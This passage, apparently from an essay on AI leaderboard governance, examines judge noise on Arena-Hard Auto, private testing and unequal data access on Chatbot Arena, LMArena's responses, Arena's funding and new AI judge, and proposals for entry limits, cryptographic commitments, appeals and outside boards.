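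A single ranking also can't represent a cycle. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 60% of the time, a Bradley-Terry ranking gives all three the same rating and predicts an even contest for every pair. This can happen when models have different strengths, or when the judge applies its criteria differently from one pair to the next. Publishing the win rate for each pair beside the ratings would reveal these cycles.

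### The tidy ranking on Arena-Hard Auto

Arena-Hard Auto consists of 500 difficult questions that people asked on Chatbot Arena. An AI judge compares each model's answers with those of a baseline model. *When Judgment Becomes Noise* (Feuer, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) examines the steps between the judge's rubric and the final ranking.

Their judges rated each pair of answers on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style. They then considered how much each criterion mattered for the subject and gave an overall verdict on a five-point scale. If a judge follows its rubric, the five ratings should largely predict the overall verdict. The researchers fitted formulas to predict the verdicts from the ratings and measured how much of the variation in the verdicts remained unexplained.

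| Judge | Unexplained variation in overall verdicts |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 26.2% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 44.6% |
| QwQ-32B, with reasoning | 51.9% |
| QwQ-32B, without reasoning | 60.0% to 60.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, with reasoning | 70.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, without reasoning | 87.4% to 90.5% |

A verdict can be sound even if a formula doesn't explain it. A judge might reasonably give the most weight to correctness for a mathematics question and to style for a poem, but a single formula for all 500 questions would count that difference as unexplained variation. Such differences don't as easily explain why the formula left 26% of the variation unexplained for one judge and about 90% for another when both had the same instructions. An operator whose judge behaved like DeepSeek-R1-32B couldn't honestly tell readers that its scores reflect the published rubric.

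The model rankings on the five criteria were also almost the same, with rank correlations above 0.93 for most pairs. Good models may be good at everything, or the judge may be forming a general impression and then filling in five similar ratings. An auditor can find out which by giving the judge some answers that are correct but badly written and others that are polished but wrong. If the judge can't separate correctness from writing quality, the leaderboard shouldn't have separate columns for them.

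Arena-Hard Auto then converts the verdicts into wins and losses, counting a strong preference three times as much as a weak one, and fits a Bradley-Terry model. After this step, the five criteria explained 99.8% of the variation in the scores. Feuer and colleagues argue that the conversion hides the confusion in the underlying verdicts and makes the ranking look more stable than it is.

The near-perfect fit doesn't show that the order is wrong. Averaging over hundreds of questions cancels much of the noise in single verdicts, and almost any formula will fit the totals when all five criteria rank the models alike. In a further test, rating the criteria one at a time changed the scores considerably but preserved the models' order. The study covers one benchmark and four judges, none of them a leading model even in 2025. A leaderboard operator can't tell from a smooth final table whether the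 judge followed its rubric, so somebody has to look at the raw verdicts.

Some readers already treat ranks as approximate. For *The Trust Paradox*, Sadeghi, Crisan and Lin (2026) interviewed eight computer science researchers about leaderboards. The interviewees distrusted the rankings but still used them as a rough guide, and seven chose models mainly on colleagues' recommendations. Seven also wanted leaderboards to show what each model costs to run. The interviewees preferred rankings based on human votes to fixed benchmarks, but five had known little or nothing about vote-based leaderboards beforehand, so some may have formed that preference during the interview. All eight were students or postdoctoral researchers recruited through one university and personal contacts, so the study can't show how company buyers behave.

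An operator serving readers like these would lose little by publishing bands, such as "joint first to fourth", instead of exact ranks it can't support.

### Private tests and unequal data on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena's text ranking uses human votes, so its history shows what can go wrong even without an AI judge. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined 2 million battles involving 243 models from 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025.

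The researchers found that some developers tested many unreleased versions of a model privately and then published only one score. Meta had 27 private versions on the main site in the month before it released Llama 4, and another 16 on the site's ranking for models that work with images. Google had 10 on the main site between January and March 2025. The researchers saw no private versions from academic laboratories.

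A developer that can choose its best score benefits from luck. Suppose 27 versions are equally good, and their ratings vary by chance with a standard deviation of 10 points. The highest rating will be about 20 points above the versions' true level on average. To test this on the real site, the researchers entered two identical copies of their model Aya-Vision-8B. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four models in between. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between.

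Meta's public entry was also a problem because the version of Llama 4 Maverick that did well on the site was not the one people could download. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, quotes the site's operators as saying that Meta should have made clearer that it had customised the entry "to optimize for human preference". The operators released more than 2,000 of the entry's head-to-head battles, added the downloadable version to the site and tightened their rules.

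Developers also received very different amounts of data. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of all the site's data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models shared 29.7%. On some days, a single model from Google or OpenAI appeared in up to 34% of battles, while the highest figure for a model from Reka, a small company, was 3.3%. A developer that supplied its model through its own service could record every question the model received, while one whose model ran elsewhere could ask for only 20% of the data from its battles. Private versions also brought in more data. When the researchers went from one to three, the share of questions they collected rose from 5.9% to 19.4%.

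This data can help a developer raise its scores. The researchers trained copies of a model on different mixtures of data, and its win rate on Arena-Hard rose from 23.5% with no Chatbot Arena data to 49.9% when such data made up 70% of the mixture. The gains on other tasks were limited. An AI judge grades Arena-Hard, so the result shows that training on a leaderboard's questions can improve a model's results with an AI judge, but it is weaker evidence that the same training would improve its results with human voters.

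The site had effectively stopped showing 205 of the 243 models, although it officially listed only 47 as retired. Of the models it dropped without notice, 64% were open-weight or fully open-source. Removals matter because a Bradley-Terry ranking uses shared opponents to compare models that were never matched directly. If visitors start asking harder questions after a model is removed, its rating still depends on the earlier, easier ones.

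Researchers at Cohere, whose models compete on the site, led the study. They disclosed this and said they began the project after noticing that their own model seemed to appear too rarely. Their case shows why a competitor can be a determined auditor and why readers need to know who the auditor is.

### The operators' reply and what changed

The site's operators, who had renamed it LMArena, disputed much of this. *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* said that their policy on private testing had been public since March 2024 and allowed any developer to take part. It also said that they had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025, two to three times as many as for OpenAI or xAI.

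Some of the disagreement is about which models count as open. LMArena objected to a figure of 8.8% for open models and gave 40.9% instead. The paper's 8.9% covers only fully open-source models. Adding its 29.7% for open-weight models gives 38.6%, which is close to LMArena's figure.

LMArena was right to criticise the paper's simulation of private testing. The simulated gain depends on how much the researchers assumed the versions would vary. The paper also reports inconsistent gains, about 100 points for 10 versions in one place and about 50 points for 20 in another. LMArena put the real gain at around 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said it would disappear as new people voted. Even 11 points could be worth two or three places where models' scores are as close as they were around the two identical copies.

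LMArena replied that the copies' margins of error overlapped. This is true, but it doesn't answer the criticism. The copies' scores differed only by luck, and the objection is to letting a developer choose which score to publish. Willison was disappointed that LMArena's first response on social media skipped this point, because private testing with unpublished scores encourages companies to game the ranking and hides useful information about their models' failures.

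LMArena did change some of its rules. The table compares the paper's five recommendations with the policy in October 2026, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*. (The company shortened its name to Arena in January 2026.)

| Recommendation from Singh and colleagues | Arena's policy in October 2026 |
|---|---|
| Publish every score, including those of private versions | Developers see private results first and can withdraw a version. They can't stop the test of a public model. |
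| Limit private versions, for example to three at a time | No fixed limit beyond what Arena's system can handle |
| Remove equal shares of proprietary, open-weight and open-source models | No such rule |
| Choose battles that reduce uncertainty fastest | Public models usually have an equal chance of appearing, with some adjustments |
| List every removed model | Adopted |

LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy* introduced the list of retired models in June 2025, and a public log of changes to the method followed in July. Arena now marks a privately tested model's score as preliminary until the model has received enough votes after its release. In its reply to the paper, LMArena had promised this only for developers that tested more than 10 versions at once, with a threshold of 2,000 new votes. The current rule covers more models but doesn't specify how many votes are required.

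Fresh votes remove most of the luck from a score, but a developer that used private tests to find the version the site's visitors like best keeps that advantage. Arena considers such testing useful because it helps developers identify their best models. It is useful if the visitors want what other users want, but less so for a hospital or a law firm.

### Who owns Arena, and its own AI judge

Chatbot Arena began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, and became a company in April 2025. Its founders include Anastasios Angelopoulos, the statistician behind prediction-powered inference, so it has ample expertise. Roof and Drew's *AI Evaluation Startup LMArena Valued at $1.7 Billion in New Funding Round* reports that it raised $150 million at that valuation in January 2026, in a round led by Felicis and the University of California. By October it was worth $3.1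 billion, according to *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026). The leaders of that round were Lightspeed, which had also led a funding round for Anthropic in 2025, and Khosla Ventures, an early investor in OpenAI.

In *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*, Constantin (2026) reports that Arena's paid evaluation service brings in revenue at a rate of $100 million a year. Any ranked developer that buys the service is paying the organization that ranks it. There is no evidence that payment affects the ranks. Arena has published its ranking code and some of its data, but outsiders can't fully check the ranking without the rest. Arena's listing policy also doesn't require it to disclose how much it earns from each ranked developer.

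Arena has also started to use an AI judge. It ranks agents, models that carry out tasks with tools, without relying on pairwise votes. It assigns models to sessions at random, measures signals such as whether the user approved of the result, and averages each model's effect on them. One signal concerns the commands an agent types into a computer. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, Arena used simple rules to decide which failed commands were the agent's fault, but the rules sometimes counted correct tests and empty searches as failures. On October 12, 2026, Arena replaced them with an AI judge.

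The judge may well be more accurate, but Arena changed the scoring formula on the same day, and many models moved. A reader can't tell from the changelog entry how much of the movement came from the judge. The entry links to a page of technical definitions, but it doesn't name the judge or report how often it agrees with people.

A consortium can also run a leaderboard. MLCommons, whose members include technology companies and universities, runs AILuminate, a safety benchmark that uses a set of evaluator models to decide whether replies are safe. Because the consortium controls the evaluators, no single developer can pick the ones that suit it best. However, the members include Google, Meta and Microsoft, whose models AILuminate has graded, and all of them would benefit if the evaluators were lenient with every model. The people who check AILuminate's verdicts should therefore come from outside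 the membership.

### Who may submit, and which results appear

The rules in this section and the next two are the author's synthesis, and operators will need to adapt them. First, the leaderboard should rank only models that people can use, and each developer should get the same small number of official entries per release. Arena already requires open weights or a public service, with a limited exception for models about to be released. For those, the developer must confirm in writing that the tested model is the one it will release. An operator with an AI judge can check this cheaply by later sending 100 of the questions to the public version and comparing the scores.

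A limit on entries matters more with an AI judge and a fixed set of questions than it did on Chatbot Arena. Suppose each version's win rate varies by chance with a standard deviation of 2 points. The best of three versions will score about 1.7 points too high on average, and the best of 27 about 4 points too high. No new votes will correct these scores, so the error stays in the ranking until the operator changes the questions.

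Testing helps developers find faults before the public does, and a company with many models has more to test. Limiting how many versions a company can enter restricts that testing, but the operator can meet the need with a separate set of practice questions. The limit should also cover subsidiaries and partners, because a company could otherwise enter extra versions under another name.

Every official entry should also lead to a published score, even if the developer dislikes it. Singh and colleagues see no scientific justification for letting developers hide scores. There is a commercial justification, because an early score could reveal a secret product or embarrass a company over a version it never meant to sell. Some developers might stop submitting early versions. Delaying publication would address most of these concerns. The operator could publish private results under code names when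 the developer releases the model, or after six months if it never does.

Readers then have to trust the operator not to hide an unfavorable result during the delay. A cryptographic commitment can help. Before the developer sees a score, the operator publishes a fingerprint of a file that contains the entry's code name, its score and a long random number. The random number stops outsiders from working out the score by trying every possibility. When the delay ends, the operator releases the file so that anyone can check it against the fingerprint. Until then, the number of fingerprints shows how many entries are waiting. If Meta's 27 versions had gone through such a system, readers would have known that 27 tests were unpublished, though not whose they were.

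*TRUST* (Huang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) proposes "tamper-proof leaderboards" as one use of a decentralised auditing system. Programs, language models and people would vote on whether work is sound. Auditors would put up money and could lose it for voting dishonestly, and the system would record every decision on a blockchain, a shared ledger that no single company controls. The researchers prove that, under their assumptions, the system reaches correct decisions even if up to 30% of participants are malicious.

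Honest auditors can still make the same mistakes, as the earlier studies of judge panels showed, and recording a biased verdict permanently doesn't remove the bias. In the researchers' tests, the system was right 72.4% of the time, which was better than the alternatives they tried but not good enough to settle a close ranking. Most leaderboards need only the fingerprints, which cost almost nothing and don't require a blockchain.

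### Choosing and changing the judge

An operator shouldn't use a judge from a ranked developer's model family unless the operator publishes the judge's error rates separately for each developer's models. The earlier tests for self-preference showed that such a judge may score models from its own family too high or too low, even when it agrees well with people overall.

A complete ban would be simpler and look fairer, but the companies with the strongest judges also have models in most rankings, so a ban could force an operator to use a weaker judge that makes more mistakes about every model. A judge from an unranked company can also favour models trained on its answers. The milder rule requires human grading, which costs about $4,500 for each new model at the earlier prices. An operator that can't afford this can add a second judge from another company and mark close results as unresolved.

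Human votes need the same attention. In May 2026, Arena began counting votes from conversations that it had turned into battles partway through. It found that voters favoured the answer on the left and models from the company whose model had written the earlier replies. Arena added both effects to its Bradley-Terry model to correct for them.

The operator should give developers and readers notice before changing the judge, perhaps 30 days, along with each model's score under the old and new judges. Arena announced its new AI judge on the day the change appeared, which left nobody time to object. However, a notice period keeps a faulty method in use for another month and gives developers time to tune their models to the new judge. The operator can limit this tuning by withholding the new judge's prompt until the change takes effect. If a fault is serious, the operator should suspend the affected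 scores at once and explain why.

When the judge changes, the operator should re-score old entries, as in the earlier routine for replacing a judge. Arena has promised to recalculate past scores for its October change, as it did for a similar change in September. Before the September change, Arena measured whether an agent fixed its mistakes after a user corrected it, so an agent that got things right the first time earned no credit. If Arena had scored new models under a better definition and left the old scores alone, it would have mixed two different measurements in one column.

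Re-scoring with an AI judge costs little, so the main objection to it is that it changes published rankings. A company may have advertised a first place it no longer holds, and a buyer may have relied on it. The operator should therefore keep every earlier version of the ranking online, labeled with its date and the judge's version.

Comparisons over time can mislead if earlier results aren't re-scored. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) ranked 13 AI companies on how much they disclose. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025. Some companies did disclose less, but the researchers had also revised the criteria and added companies, so the averages alone don't show how much disclosure declined.

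### Appeals, conflicts and an outside board

A developer should be able to challenge a verdict and get a decision from people who didn't choose the judge. But developers have a reason to report only the mistakes that hurt them, so an ordinary appeals process can make scores less accurate.

Suppose a model answers 800 of 1,000 questions correctly. The judge fails 30 correct answers and passes 30 incorrect ones, so the model still scores 80%, its true accuracy. If the developer appeals the 30 wrong failures and wins every time, the model's score rises to 83%. The score of a rival model doesn't change if its developer lacks the staff to read 1,000 verdicts.

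The operator can prevent this by treating an appeal as a reason to check the judge, not as a request for extra points. For every failed answer that the developer challenges, human graders also examine a randomly chosen passed answer from the same model, without knowing which answer passed. If they find a fault in the rubric, the operator corrects it and re-scores every model. Otherwise, the operator uses their findings to update the judge's error rates. A fee, refunded after a successful appeal, would discourage companies from challenging everything, but it should be low enough for a university group to pay.

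The transparency index gives companies a chance to clarify their practices, and Wan and colleagues found that companies that engaged more with this process scored considerably higher. That is partly the purpose of an index that encourages disclosure, but on a leaderboard of model quality it would be a warning that the ranking was measuring how much effort companies put into dealing with the operator.

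The operator also has to declare its conflicts of interest. For a company like Arena, that would mean listing the ranked developers that pay it, the share of revenue each provides, and any major investor with a stake in a ranked developer. If customer contracts are confidential, publishing ranges such as "5% to 10% of revenue" would protect the exact terms while showing readers whether the operator could afford to lose a customer. The operator also needs a rule for staff conflicts. Kevin Klyman, one of the index's lead authors, took a job at Google in October 2025. The index's report discloses this and states that the team had finalised the scores beforehand, that he did no further work on the project, and that a colleague reviewed his contributions.

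Disclosing a conflict of interest doesn't remove it, so a leaderboard that affects sales should also have an outside board. An advisory board and other researchers reviewed the transparency index's criteria. But an operator under commercial pressure can ignore advice, so a leaderboard's board should have the power to choose the auditor, approve a change of judge, decide appeals and suspend a score. Its members could include a statistician, specialists in the benchmark's subject and people who buy or use the models. Developers whose models are ranked could give evidence to the board but shouldn't have a vote.

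A board costs money and slows decisions, which matters when new models arrive every week. To limit delays, it can leave routine additions to the operator and meet only about judges, appeals and audits. Board members may also grow close to the operator that invited them, especially if it pays them. Fixed terms would help, as would letting an outside body, such as a professional society, appoint some members. For a small academic benchmark, two researchers from other universities with the power to block a change of judge would probably be enough.
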